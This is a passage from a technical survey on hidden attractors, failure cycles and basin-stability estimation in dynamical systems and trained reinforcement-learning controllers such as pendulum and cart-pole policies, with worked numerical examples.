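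Leonov and Kuznetsov connect this work to the crashes of a YF-22 fighter in April 1992 and a Gripen in August 1993, which they use to illustrate the possible effects of saturated actuators and pilot-involved oscillations. They don't show that a hidden attractor caused either crash.

### When the solver jumps over the cycle

A phase-locked loop is a circuit that adjusts its own oscillator until it keeps time with an incoming signal. *Limitations of PLL simulation* (Bianchi, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2015) models the circuit with two variables, the state of a filter and the phase difference between the signals. The circuit locks when the phase difference settles to a constant. The model also has a stable cycle on which the phase keeps slipping and the circuit never locks, with an unstable cycle close by. Starting from a phase difference of zero, the circuit locks if the initial filter state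 is 0.00555 but not if it is 0.005.

Bianchi and colleagues simulated the circuit in Simulink from a filter state of 0.1318. It locked with the default error tolerance but never locked when they set the tolerance to 0.001 or smaller. In a commercial version of the circuit simulator SPICE, the circuit also locked with the default settings, but limiting the time step to one millisecond revealed the oscillation.

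The cause is the narrow gap between the two cycles. Trajectories in the gap should wind back onto the stable cycle, but if the gap is narrower than one solver step, the computed trajectory can jump across it into the basin of the locked state. Even a tester who chose a starting state in the gap would then see a success. Because the step length is part of F, a controller could pass every test in a simulator with a coarse step and still fail on the machine.

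Local checks do not detect the appearance of a cycle like this. *Nonlinear analysis of charge-pump phase-locked loop* (2020), which covers a related circuit, notes that a hidden oscillation can end global stability while the locked states remain stable. The locked state can therefore be stable at input frequencies where the circuit does not always lock.

### Applying the procedure to a neural controller

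Lurie's form allows one nonlinear function of one signal. The torque-limited pendulum has two nonlinearities even without a neural controller, because gravity contributes sin θ and the motor clips the torque. A network that read only a single combined signal would count as one function ψ, however many units it contained. But most policies read several state variables separately. Each unit in the first layer applies its own nonlinearity to its own combination of them, and later layers act on the results. With thousands of such units, a single gain g and amplitude a can't describe the loop.

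Engineers can still assume that every state variable follows a sine wave and solve for all the amplitudes and phases together. *An Approach for the Qualitative Graphical Representation of the Describing Function* (2026) cites an extension to more than one nonlinearity but calls the method itself non-rigorous. The theorem behind the procedure above covers only the scalar case. A sine wave is also a poor approximation unless the rest of the loop filters out the higher frequencies that the network adds.

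*Formalizing Neuromorphic Control Systems* (2025) applies describing functions to a brain-inspired controller that acts in brief, separate events. The analysis treats the controller as a single function that maps the measured signal and its rate of change to the action, which keeps the problem close to the scalar case. It assumes the predicted cycle is stable.

Continuation adapts more easily because it needs only a simulator, not the network's equations. A tester could blend a simple linear controller with the trained policy and shift the weight from the controller to the policy in small steps. This works only if the blended system has an attractor to follow from the start and that attractor survives until the policy has all the weight. Continuation from the linear controller would miss a failure attractor that first appears when the policy has 60% of the weight, so a search that finds nothing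 is only weak evidence that no failure attractor exists.

Recent work on neural networks has made more progress in classifying attractors than in finding them. Zaman, Khan and de Jong (2026), in *Reconstructing hidden attractors with reservoir computing*, trained networks of coupled oscillators to imitate a chaotic system. The system has no equilibria, so its attractor is hidden. They trained only the output layer, then fed the output back as input so that the network ran on its own. For each of three designs, they tried 420 combinations of settings.

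To check whether an imitation was hidden too, they searched numerically for equilibria of the closed loop and started trajectories nearby. If none of these trajectories reproduced the attractor, they called it only a candidate hidden attractor, because the search could have missed an equilibrium. When every oscillator influenced every other, 33 settings gave candidates, and only one of those matched the long-run statistics of the original. When the oscillators were linked in a ring, 14 of 86 candidates matched. A modified ring that cannot have equilibria produced 144 attractors, all hidden by construction, and 47 of them matched.

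In at least one case, the trained network had an equilibrium that the original system lacks, and a trajectory started near it reached the imitation attractor. In one example, adding more varied training data moved the extra equilibrium but didn't remove it. A learned simulator can reproduce a system's motion closely and still get its basins wrong, which matters to anyone using it to look for failures. The check works on a network with many nonlinear units, but the tester must already have an attractor to check.

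Other ways to find that first attractor rely less on the structure of the equations. *Approximating hidden chaotic attractors via parameter switching* (2018) describes an algorithm that approximates an attractor by switching a parameter between values during the simulation. *Hidden chaotic attractors in fractional-order systems* (2018) uses trial and error for its own examples. Trial and error is much less promising in high dimensions, where a million random starts can miss a stable state.

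Evolutionary search guides its trials by scoring a population of candidates, keeping the best and varying them to produce the next generation. Ivan Zelinka applied it to hidden chaotic attractors in 2016, and researchers have since used it on trained policies. The search can treat the whole closed loop as a black box, however many units the network has, but it needs a score that improves as candidates get closer to the attractor.

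## Failure cycles found in trained pendulum and cart-pole controllers

Cyranka and colleagues made the most direct search so far for failure attractors in trained controllers. They applied evolutionary search to the torque-limited pendulum and to the cart-pole, in which a cart moves along a track to swing up a hanging pole and balance it. The cart-pole has four state variables, twice as many as the pendulum. They found starting states from which controllers with good average scores do badly, and in some cases they proved that the closed loop contains a cycle that never settles at the goal.

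### A deep network and its simpler copies

For each task they trained a deep network with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and then derived simpler controllers from it. A small network, with 10 units for the pendulum and 25 for the cart-pole, learned to imitate the deep network's actions on states recorded during training. A search program looked for short formulas that did the same. Imitation alone produced a pendulum formula with a mean return of −1,061, so they went on to tune the formulas' constants for a higher return. They also tested a pendulum formula that Landajuela and colleagues had published in 2021:

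u = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω)/cos θ + 0.27

An engineer can read this formula in full, which makes it more attractive for real hardware than a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters. Its mean return in the training simulator is −150, about the same as the deep network's −149.

That simulator uses the semi-implicit Euler scheme, which updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the angle. The explicit Euler scheme uses the old velocity instead. Both approximate the same physics, but switching to the explicit scheme lowers the published formula's score to −703, while the deep network scores −138.

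| Pendulum controller | Semi-implicit, 0.05 s (training) | Explicit, 0.05 s | Semi-implicit, 0.025 s, halved | Explicit, 0.025 s, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −149 | −139 |
| Small network | −157 | −304 | −156 | −145 |
| Distilled formula, tuned by evolution | −165 | −659 | −166 | −510 |
| Distilled formula, tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 | −216 | −455 |
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −159 | −497 |

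The last two columns show half the reported returns, because halving the time step doubles the number of rewards in an episode of the same duration. The returns therefore double even if the pendulum moves identically. Cyranka and colleagues treat the published formula's fall from −150 to −318 at the shorter step as a sign of fragility, but the deep network's return also fell, from −149 to −298. After the correction, halving the step under the semi-implicit scheme changes the returns very little, and the drop in returns comes from the explicit scheme.

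The explicit scheme adds energy to the swing. Near the hanging position with the motor off, it multiplies the size of a small swing by √(1 + 15h²) at every step of length h. With h = 0.05 that factor is about 1.019, so a free swing doubles in roughly two seconds. The semi-implicit scheme doesn't produce this growth. A controller that only just catches the rod under one scheme can therefore fail to catch it under the other.

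### From a bad start to a proved cycle

Cyranka and colleagues define two kinds of trajectory to search for. A persistent solution stays more than a distance ε from the goal for a whole episode, but it may be only a long transient. A persistent periodic orbit repeats exactly after some number of steps and stays more than ε from the goal forever.

The search maximizes the total penalty along a trajectory. For the pendulum, the penalty is the reward with its sign reversed. The cart-pole's reward is only the cosine of the pole's angle, so its penalty also includes half the squared speeds of the cart and the pole. The rule that ends an episode when the cart leaves the track is switched off. The search algorithm, CMA-ES, draws each generation of starts from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes that distribution towards the starts with the highest penalties.

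The next stage searches for a cycle near each bad trajectory. It takes a stretch of the trajectory that almost closes on itself and treats all m states in that stretch as unknowns. Newton's method then adjusts them together until each state leads to the next and the last leads back to the first. If the pendulum goes all the way round, the angle at the end of the cycle can differ from the starting angle by 2π.

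The result satisfies these equations only up to rounding error, so the last stage is a proof that a true cycle lies nearby. Write X for the list of states and G(X) for the amounts by which the equations fail, so that G(X) = 0 means an exact cycle. Let X̄ be the computed cycle and A an approximate inverse of the derivative of G at X̄. Then consider the map

T(X) = X − A·G(X)

T leaves a point X fixed exactly when G(X) = 0. If T sends some ball around X̄ into itself and brings any two points in the ball closer together, then by a classical theorem the ball contains exactly one such point. The computer therefore has to check that T moves X̄ only a little and that the derivative of G changes little across the ball.

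It checks them with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval and rounds the ends outwards after every operation, so the interval always contains the exact answer. Alonso Mozo, Hénot and Lappicy (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Rigorously Locate Periodic Orbits in Discrete Dynamics*, work through a small example, the map x → 3.2x(1 − x), which has a cycle of two states. They start from the rough guess 0.51 and 0.79. T moves this guess by less than 0.0128, and within 0.0156 of the guess it shrinks gaps between points to at most a third. This proves that a true cycle lies within 0.0156 of the guess. A guess with more digits reduces the error to around 10⁻¹².

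The proof shows that a cycle exists, but not that it attracts nearby trajectories. To check whether it does, Alonso Mozo and colleagues multiply the derivatives of f around the cycle and confirm that every eigenvalue of the product has absolute value below 1. Cyranka and colleagues instead argue that a simulation-based search finds only stable solutions. That is usually reasonable, because small errors push a simulated trajectory off an unstable cycle, but one of their results seems to be an exception.

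Certifying a persistent solution that isn't a cycle requires running the whole simulation in interval arithmetic, and the intervals can grow out of control because of the wrapping effect. Suppose the possible states fill a square and one step of the simulation rotates it by 45 degrees. Interval arithmetic can store only an upright box, and the smallest upright box around the tilted square is 1.41 times as wide. Twenty such steps widen the box about a thousandfold, although the true set of states hasn't grown.

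Wide networks make the problem worse because each unit sums hundreds of inputs, and interval arithmetic adds their widths even when the errors would cancel. The deep cart-pole network has layers of 400 and 300 units. Its episodes in the search ran for 2,000 steps, and each step's widened box was the input to the next. Cyranka and colleagues could not bound the penalties of its persistent solutions. Even for one of the pendulum formulas, a 1,000-step trajectory needed numbers with 163 bits of precision, about three times the usual 53. The cycle proof largely avoids this problem because it treats each state in the cycle as a separate unknown and passes it through the network only once.

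### Stalled, hanging and whirling pendulums

In the training simulator, the worst 1,000-step return the search found was −9,870 for a distilled formula, −927 for the small network, −874 for the published formula and −426 for the deep network.

The first figure, −9,870, comes from a single unstable state with no basin around it. A pendulum that hangs motionless loses π² at every step, or 9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, which is exactly the loss reported. In that state sin θ and ω are both zero, so the formula outputs no torque and the rod never moves. But near the bottom the formula pushes in the direction of motion, so any small movement grows. For one of the two formulas of this length, Cyranka and colleagues list starts that match the hanging position to five decimal places, and the rod still swings up and settles within 11 seconds.

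A more serious failure appears with the two shortest distilled formulas. From some starts, the rod stays near 2.73 radians for all 1,000 steps, for a return of about −7,483. At that angle, 24 degrees from the bottom, the motor keeps pushing the rod towards the top, but its full torque only balances gravity. The pendulum has no friction, so a small wobble around this angle stays the same size while the torque is constant. A whole region of starting states should therefore remain stuck there indefinitely. The starts that failed had speeds of about 0.2, well inside the range used in training.

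The gradient-tuned formula, which has the worst training score in the table, also has proven cycles in the training simulator. These cycles last between 1.75 and 1.9 seconds, and the rod makes full turns in one direction or the other. It passes the top on every turn but moves too fast to stop, so it never reaches the goal of being upright and at rest. The other nine distilled formulas have proven cycles only under the explicit scheme.

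### Failures of the controller and failures of the simulator

A cycle that appears under one integration scheme but not another could be caused by a fault in the controller or by simulator error. Shrinking the time step helps to tell which, because both schemes then approach the true equations of motion. If the controller is the cause, the cycle should appear under both schemes at small time steps, and its duration should converge to the same value.

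The published formula's cycle persists as the time step shrinks. Under the explicit scheme it lasts 1.40 seconds at a step of 0.05, 1.66 at 0.01 and 1.84 at 0.001. Under the semi-implicit scheme it lasts 2.02 seconds at 0.01 and 1.87 at 0.001. But Cyranka and colleagues did not prove a cycle under the semi-implicit scheme at 0.05, the setting used in training, and the worst return they found there is much better than a pendulum whirling for 1,000 steps would get. The coarse training simulator appears to have hidden a real fault, much as a coarse solver hid the oscillation in the phase-locked loop.

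Another formula shows the opposite pattern. Under the explicit scheme, cycles have been proved for it at step sizes of 0.05 and 0.025 but not at 0.0125, where all the recorded bad starts settle at the goal within about 7.4 seconds. The coarser steps probably cause its cycles.

Rychlik (2026) proves in *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof In Analysis* that simulation alone can create an attractor. In his two-variable system, both variables decay to zero from positive starting values, one of them very quickly. A standard integration method with a step of 0.1 overshoots so far that zero repels the fast variable. Using interval arithmetic, he shows that every simulated trajectory starting in a box around (1, 1) becomes trapped around a cycle of four states that the original system doesn't have.

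Shrinking the time step is an imperfect test of how a controller would behave on a real machine, because the controller in Cyranka and colleagues' simulations acts once per step. A shorter step therefore makes the physics more accurate and also lets the controller react more often. A physical pendulum with a controller running 20 times a second would combine exact physics with slow reactions. None of their settings reproduces that combination, so the published formula could either leave such a pendulum whirling or control it well.

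### A cycle in the deep cart-pole network

The search found no stable cycle for the deep pendulum network. It found one for the deep cart-pole network, and Cyranka and colleagues proved that this cycle exists. They believe this was the first such proof for a deep network controller. Because a cycle rarely lasts a whole number of steps, the proof treats the step length as an unknown, so it holds for step lengths within 2% of 0.01 and 0.005 seconds. The cycle lasts about 0.7 seconds at both step lengths and under both numerical schemes, which suggests that it comes from the controller rather than the simulation method.

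This cycle is also almost harmless, and most people would call it a balanced pole with a slight wobble. The pole leans by at most 0.06 radians, or about 3.5 degrees, and the state stays about 0.04 from the goal, ignoring the cart's position. The cycle counts as a persistent periodic orbit when ε is 0.03 but as a success when ε is 0.1.

### Are larger controllers more robust?

Cyranka and colleagues infer that controllers with more parameters are more robust. The pendulum returns fit this, since the deep network keeps its score under every scheme, the formulas do not, and the small network falls in between. The worst penalties at the cart-pole's training setting follow the same order.

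Other cart-pole results don't fit this pattern. With the semi-implicit scheme and a step of 0.005, the worst 2,000-step penalty was about 396,000 for the deep network, 798,000 for the small network and 11,000 for the formula. In the training simulator, the small network's mean penalty was 404, slightly better than the deep network's 426.

All three cart-pole formulas take only the pole's angle and angular velocity as inputs, so they can't respond to the cart's position. In one failure, the pole stands almost upright while the cart accelerates away along the track. A much longer formula with the same two inputs could fail in the same way.

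The sample is small, with one deep network and one small network per task, and the simpler controllers are all copies of those deep networks. The search could also have missed failures in the deep networks, because a small basin has little effect on trajectories that start far from it. Trajectories that start just outside the basin take longer to reach the goal, but in the scalar loop each halving of the distance to the boundary adds only about one step. The results are a good reason to test a short formula before using it, but they are weak evidence that a large network is safe.

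### Mapping the boundaries of a policy's basins

CMA-ES finds individual bad starting states, but a map of the state space could show where whole basins lie. In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) draw such maps using the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast neighbouring starts separate. Neighbouring starts on opposite sides of a basin boundary end up far apart, so the exponent should be high along the boundary.

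To compute it, they lay a grid over the state space and run the policy for T steps from every grid point. At each point they subtract its final state from the final states of its neighbours and divide by the grid spacing. This gives a matrix J that describes how the loop deforms a small patch of starts. If s is the largest factor by which J stretches any small displacement, the exponent is

σ = (1/T) ln s

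In the scalar loop, each step halves small differences near zero, so σ is −0.69 there. At the boundary, x = 1, each step doubles them, so σ is +0.69. Beyond the boundary σ is even higher, because the trajectories diverge. A clear ridge appears only when trajectories settle on both sides. A ridge can also run through a single basin, for example where a pendulum swings up to the left from one start and to the right from a neighboring one, so the tester still has to check where the trajectories end.

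Nasir and Zenati score unwanted attractors by simulating many random starts and plotting a histogram of the final states. The first score is the sum of the peaks outside the goal divided by the peak at the goal. The second also weights each outside peak by the share of new runs from it that never reach the goal. On MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the map of a trained policy shows strong separation at the valley walls and a spiral where the car builds up speed. Nearly all trajectories join one route to the goal, and both scores are zero.

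A trained pendulum policy also scores zero, and Nasir and Zenati describe its exponent map as low and flat. They compute a guarantee for starts within 1.6 of the goal. The highest exponent in that region is 0.7158 over 20 steps, which means differences can grow by a factor of about 1.6 million in one simulated second. Two starts must therefore be within 3 × 10⁻⁸ of each other to guarantee that they end up within 0.05. That much growth is hard to reconcile with a flat map, since gravity alone would stretch differences near the top by a factor of roughly 100. The guarantee also requires the highest exponent over the whole region, but the grid gives exponents only at its own points. Finally, the guarantee limits how far two trajectories can separate, but it doesn't show that either reaches the goal.

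The number of simulation steps needed for a map is the number of grid points times the number of steps run from each. With 100 points along each axis, a pendulum needs 10,000 starts, and a system with eight state variables needs 10¹⁶. For LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight variables, Nasir and Zenati varied only the horizontal and vertical position and set the other six variables to zero. The map shows two strong routes away from the landing pad, and the unwanted peaks add up to 3.9 times the peak at the goal. This two-dimensional slice was enough to show that the policy was badly flawed, but a basin that contains only moving or tilted landers would not appear in it.

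### Chaos in larger tasks

For walking robots, researchers have measured how trajectories separate without trying to map basins. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) estimated long-run Lyapunov exponents for policies from three training algorithms, with three training runs per task and 20 starts per run. A positive exponent means that small differences grow exponentially, and if the motion also stays bounded, the loop is chaotic. Two of the algorithms, SAC and TD3, gave stable loops on cart-pole tasks. All three gave chaotic loops on Walker and Cheetah, simulated two-legged runners with 18 state variables. In one Walker example, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees made the trajectories separate after about 50 steps and noticeably changed the total reward.

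The mean return is then a poor guide to any single run. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) illustrates this with two trajectories whose starts differ by a single rounding unit. One reaches the goal and the other ends in a failure basin, so neither receives the mean return.

Chaotic motion doesn't always lead to failure, since Talele and Byl's biped moved chaotically but stayed upright. In *GIFT* (2026), however, Young and Pugeault attribute some of a simulated humanoid's falls to chaos. With SAC, the Lyapunov exponent on the walking task was 0.19 per step, so small errors doubled about every four steps. They took the best of 128 trajectories and trained the policy further to follow it, which lowered the exponent to 0.003 and raised the mean reward from 920 to 940 out of 1,000. A policy with a low exponent can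 still fail completely. PPO policies earned a reward of only 28 on the same task, yet their exponent was 0.012, presumably because a robot that has already fallen moves predictably.

Neither study of walking robots identifies a second attractor or outlines its basin. If someone found a second attracting cycle in one of these robots, the proof method could probably handle it. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) uses interval arithmetic to study a language model whose output feeds back in as its next input, a loop with 896 state variables. It proves that a cycle of eight states exists and attracts nearby states, and that two attracting cycles coexist at another setting. The loop has no task to fail at, but it has more than 200 times as many state variables as the cart-pole.

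## Basin stability: measuring how much of the state space leads to failure

Mapping a basin becomes impossible beyond a few dimensions, but its size is much easier to estimate. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed using that size as a measure of how stable an attractor is. Basin stability is the probability that a start drawn from the reference distribution lies in the attractor's basin. Let ρ be the density of that distribution, and let 1_B(x) equal 1 when x is in the basin and 0 otherwise. Then

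S = ∫ 1_B(x) ρ(x) dx

If the goal is the only acceptable attractor, the probability of failure is p = 1 − S.

We can estimate S by drawing N starts from ρ, simulating each one until its end state is clear, and counting the number M that reach the attractor. The estimate is M/N. The runs are independent and each either reaches the attractor or doesn't, so the standard error is √(S(1 − S)/N).

The number of state variables doesn't appear in this formula because the estimate uses only a yes or no from each run, not the shape of the basin. With 500 runs, the standard error is below 0.023 whether the system has two variables or 300. However, each run takes longer in a larger system, and the size of the basin may change with the number of variables.

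### Synchrony in a network with 300 variables

Menck and colleagues popularised the measure through a result about networks of oscillators. Power grids and brains both rely on many units staying synchronised. Linear analysis suggests that randomly wired networks should synchronise most easily, yet real power grids and brain networks are much more regular.

Menck and colleagues simulated networks of 100 Rössler oscillators, each a chaotic system with three variables. They started from a ring in which every oscillator was linked to its eight nearest neighbours, then rewired a growing share of the links at random. For each network they tried ten coupling strengths, with 500 random starts at each. The synchronous state's average basin stability fell exponentially as the wiring became more random, even though its linear stability improved. They conjecture that real networks are a compromise between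 these two kinds of stability. The simulations support the trade-off but don't show that it shaped any real network.

### A pendulum that can whirl

Few researchers seem to have estimated basin stability for trained controllers, but a simple pendulum is enough to show the calculation. Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues (2017), in *Bounding the first exit from the basin*, study one with friction and a constant driving torque:

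φ″ = 1 − 0.1φ′ − 8 sin(φ + 0.125)

Here φ is the angle from the resting position. The rod either comes to rest or whirls forever at an average speed of about 10, where friction balances the torque. A sample of 20,000 starts, drawn uniformly from angles within 60 degrees of rest and speeds of up to 5 in either direction, gave an estimated basin stability of 0.9874 for the resting state, so about 252 starts led to whirling. The estimated failure probability is therefore 1.26%, with a standard error of 0.08 percentage points, or about 6% of the estimate.

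The failures lie near the corners of the box because the rod needs enough energy to go over the top. If we include the work done by the constant torque in the potential energy, friction can only lower the total energy. To pass over the top in the direction of the torque, the rod needs about 13.0 units of energy more than it has at rest, and it needs even more to go the other way. A rod that starts at its resting angle with a speed of 5 has only 12.5 units more than at rest, so it must settle. Starting 60 degrees away adds as much as 4.1 units, which is enough for some of the fastest starts to go over.

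If we limit the starting speeds to 4, no start has more than about 12.2 units, so every start settles and the basin stability is exactly 1. Making the box slightly smaller has reduced the failure probability from 1.26% to zero without any change to the pendulum.

### What a rare basin costs

For a rare failure, the absolute error of an estimate matters less than its size relative to p. The relative standard error is

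√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

Np is the expected number of failures, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. For a failure basin with probability 10⁻⁶, that means about 10⁸ runs. For the torque-limited pendulum, whose episodes last ten seconds, this would take about 32 years of simulated time. That is feasible for a pendulum, but larger simulations are slower. The median humanoid agent that Uesato and colleagues trained failed once in 110,000 episodes, so measuring its failure rate this precisely would take 11 million episodes, about 37 times as many as it was trained on.

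Very large samples are possible when each run takes little compute. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020) describes an ensemble of several billion runs of a simple model of climate tipping points. A sample of that size would land in a basin of probability 10⁻⁶ thousands of times on average.

If no run fails, the estimate of S is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is far too confident. It is better to ask how large p could be while still leaving a reasonable chance of seeing no failures. Setting that chance to 5% gives

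(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

If n independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. After 100 successful episodes, the bound is still about 3%, and lowering it to 10⁻⁶ takes about three million runs without a failure.

If the whirling pendulum's failure basin were 1,000 times smaller, a sample of 20,000 starts would have a 78% chance of missing it. The upper bound calculated after a miss, 0.015%, would be correct but about 12 times the true value.

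Basin stability works in high dimensions but poorly for rare basins. The 300-variable network was manageable because the basin being measured held a substantial share of the starting states. Menck and colleagues recommend choosing the box so that basin stability usually exceeds 1/6, the point at which 500 runs give a relative error of 10%. Someone looking for a rare failure can enlarge the box to make the failure common, but the estimate then no longer describes the starting states the machine will actually face.

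Reusing old runs saves some computation. *Bayesian Basin Tracking* (Haerter, Wagemakers and colleagues, 2026) follows basins as a parameter changes, using the estimate at one setting as a prior for the next. The method adds 20 new runs per step and draws a larger sample of 200 only when the new results don't fit the old ones. On a network of 100 Rössler oscillators, this reduced computation by a factor of 5.75 compared with taking the large sample every time, and the estimates differed from those of a conventional sample by about 0.04. That is useful for large basins, but if a failure basin with a probability of 0.1% appeared at some setting, the 20 new runs would have only a 2% chance of hitting it. Estimating rare failures with fewer runs requires methods that steer the simulation towards failure.

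### When to stop a run, and what to call its end state

Basin stability depends on where trajectories eventually end up, but a simulation can only run for a finite time. In the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, a chaotic attractor appears as one parameter rises to 24.06 and suddenly takes over part of the basins of two equilibria. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues, 2016) estimated these basins from 15,625 starting points, stopping each run when it came very close to an equilibrium or had crossed between the two halves of the state space 400 times. The estimate begins to fall at a parameter value of about 23, before the attractor exists, because some transients take more than 400 crossings to settle. A higher crossing limit would move the apparent drop closer to 24.06.

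Software can assign end states automatically. Datseris, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Global continuation as a complement to traditional continuation and bifurcation analysis*, describe three methods available in the open-source package DynamicalSystems.jl:

| Method | How it labels a run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrences | Divides the state space into cells and looks for a trajectory that keeps returning to cells it has visited | Can become very slow in systems with hundreds of variables |
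| Features | Computes statistics such as the mean of each variable, then groups similar runs | Needs statistics that separate the attractors |
| Proximity | Checks whether the trajectory comes close to a known attractor | Cannot discover a new attractor |

Researchers have used the features method on climate simulations with millions of variables, but it can miss a rare failure even when the sample includes one. The default grouping algorithm, DBSCAN, looks for dense clusters and treats isolated points as noise. It could discard one failed run among 10,000 this way, so a tester should inspect the discarded runs before reporting that every run succeeded. *Framework for global stability analysis of dynamical systems* (2023) describes two earlier tools, bSTAB and MCBB, that also treat DBSCAN's clusters as attractors.

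Datseris and colleagues warn that their software can also make the opposite mistake and classify a long transient as an attractor. Checking proximity to the goal avoids this problem when the goal is known, but the tester still has to choose how close counts as arrival. Training doesn't force a policy to hold the machine exactly at the goal. The deep cart-pole network, for example, wobbles slightly, and whether that counts as a failure depends on the tolerance.

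Haerter and colleagues changed several of these choices at once when they repeated the study of Rössler networks. They also found that basin stability declines as the wiring becomes more random, but their values were higher than the originals. They point out that the 2013 paper doesn't give every detail of its numerical integration, and they used a different integrator to avoid instabilities. They also changed an oscillator parameter from 7 to 9, drew initial states from a different box, and counted a network as synchronised when a synchrony score exceeded 0.9. Any of these changes could explain the higher values.

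### Fractal and riddled basins

Initial states near a basin boundary are hard to classify because a small numerical error can push the simulated trajectory across it. If the boundary is smooth, the share of uncertain initial states is proportional to the error, so reducing the error by a factor of ten reduces the share by the same factor. If the boundary is fractal, the share is proportional to the error raised to a power less than one. With a power of 0.2, for example, reducing the error by a factor of ten reduces the share by a factor of only 1.6.

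Schultz, Menck and colleagues tested how numerical precision affects estimates of basin stability in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016). They simulated a periodically forced pendulum with four main attractors and a fractal basin boundary, and repeated the runs with fewer and fewer digits of precision. Some starting points led to different attractors when the precision changed. But with 1,000 starting points, most estimates of basin stability stayed within one standard error of the most precise result, which suggests that errors in different directions largely cancelled.

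This cancellation wouldn't occur with a consistently biased solver. In Bianchi and colleagues' phase-locked loop, for example, the coarse solver turned failures into successes. Rare failures also require more numerical accuracy, because adding runs reduces sampling error but not misclassification. Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁶ to within 10% requires keeping the net effect of wrong labels below about one run in ten million.

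Riddled basins are worse, because every ball around a start in one, however small, contains a positive volume of starts that end elsewhere. Such a basin contains no open patch, so it can exist only under a weaker definition of attractor, one that requires the basin to have positive volume but doesn't require the attractor to draw in every nearby start. Schultz and colleagues tested a two-dimensional map with three riddled basins mixed together, and changing the numerical precision changed their estimates by up to 50%. The estimates varied much less when the team drew starts only from near one attractor, where that attractor's basin fills most of the space.

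Repeating the basin stability estimate at a lower numerical precision can show whether rounding affects it. If the two estimates differ by less than the sampling error, rounding probably has little effect. For a trained controller, the network's precision should match the deployed version, since its rounding is part of the closed loop.

### Survivability, constraints and deadlines

Basin stability ignores everything that happens before a trajectory settles. A robot that falls and slides to its destination would count as a success unless the model stops at the fall. Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues (2015), in *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, therefore start from a set of acceptable states, X⁺. Survivability at time t is the share of starts in X⁺ whose trajectories stay in X⁺ all the way to t:

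S(t) = Vol(starts that stay in X⁺ until t) / Vol(X⁺)

For a walking robot, X⁺ could be every state in which it has neither fallen nor hit anything. The tester doesn't need to identify an attractor and can stop the run at the first violation. But survivability would miss a controller that never reaches its goal but stays within X⁺, such as one that leaves a pendulum whirling forever. The standard error of a survivability estimate has the same form as that of basin stability, so measuring rare failures takes just as many runs.

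Hellmann and colleagues measured survivability in a model of the Scandinavian power grid with 236 nodes. They disturbed one node at a time, ran 300 simulations per node, and counted a failure if any node's frequency deviated by more than about 20 times the usual tolerance. The nodes' survivability did not correlate significantly with their basin stability, and they conclude that the two measures carry different information. However, they drew the starting states for basin stability from a range of frequencies 20 times as wide, so some of the disagreement may come from this difference in range.

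Constrained basin stability keeps the requirement that the trajectory reaches the right attractor and adds a condition on how it gets there. If C is the set of starts whose transients satisfy the condition, then

S_C = ∫ 1_C(x) 1_B(x) ρ(x) dx

van Kan and colleagues illustrate it with a simple model of the Earth's carbon cycle. As long as people remove carbon from the land slowly enough, every trajectory of interest eventually returns to a state with vegetation, so the basin stability of that state is 1. Some of these trajectories first spend a long time close to a global desert, which would be a catastrophe for life on the planet. Requiring a return before a deadline excludes them. For a machine, the condition could instead be a limit on temperature or motor torque, or a ban on collisions.

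Finite-time basin stability, β(T), is the probability that a trajectory reaches a chosen region around the attractor within time T, with no other conditions on the trajectory. The success rate over fixed-length episodes estimates β(T), even when a paper presents that rate as a measure of stability. As T grows, β(T) normally approaches ordinary basin stability, β.

In *Bounding the first exit from the basin*, Schultz and colleagues use it to work out how far apart repeated pushes must be. They choose the return region to be so small that a push from anywhere inside it has nearly the same effect as a push from rest. If the pushes are far enough apart for the system to return, the probability of staying in the basin through n pushes is at least

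(β − δ − ε)ⁿ

where ε allows for not starting exactly at rest and δ for trajectories that return late. With ε = 0.01, the whirling pendulum needs about 100 time units between pushes, and δ is negligible. Ten such pushes leave it in the basin with a probability of at least 80%. If each push really had an independent 98.74% chance of being harmless, the probability would be about 88% after ten pushes and would fall to half after 55.

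When pushes come faster than this, their effects can add up. Schultz and colleagues show a trajectory that leaves the basin after several pushes, though no single push from rest could have caused it. A controller that recovers from every individual push in a test may therefore still fail under a quick series.

### Trained controllers and networks

Dash's grid policies are one case where a trained policy's basin stability is known exactly, because under evenly spread starts it equals the share of cells that lead to the goal. For continuous tasks, Nasir and Zenati's histograms of final states come close to the same calculation. Random starts can only put an upper bound on the share of starts that lead to a competing attractor, so they can't establish Nasir and Zenati's conclusion, drawn from their scores, that the trained pendulum system "contains no competing attractors".

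The geometry of the state space prevents some controllers from succeeding from every start. *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* (2026) studies policies that turn an object to a chosen orientation. If the goal is a stable equilibrium of the kind the method requires, a theorem from topology implies that the closed loop must have another equilibrium, so the goal's basin can't cover every orientation. Its basin stability may still be 1, because the starts that lead to an unstable equilibrium usually have zero volume. If the other equilibrium is an attractor, its failure basin has nonzero volume, and sampling will find it if it is large enough.

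Datseris and colleagues measured the basins of trained networks that act as memories rather than controllers. Each network had 500 units and had to remember the last nonzero value on each of two inputs, which gives four possible memories. They trained a series of networks with different values of a setting that controls how strongly past activity persists. The error was lowest when the network had exactly four attractors, all equilibria with large basins of similar size, and inputs could switch the network between them neither too easily nor with too much difficulty. At low values of the setting, many other attractors appeared and the error was higher.

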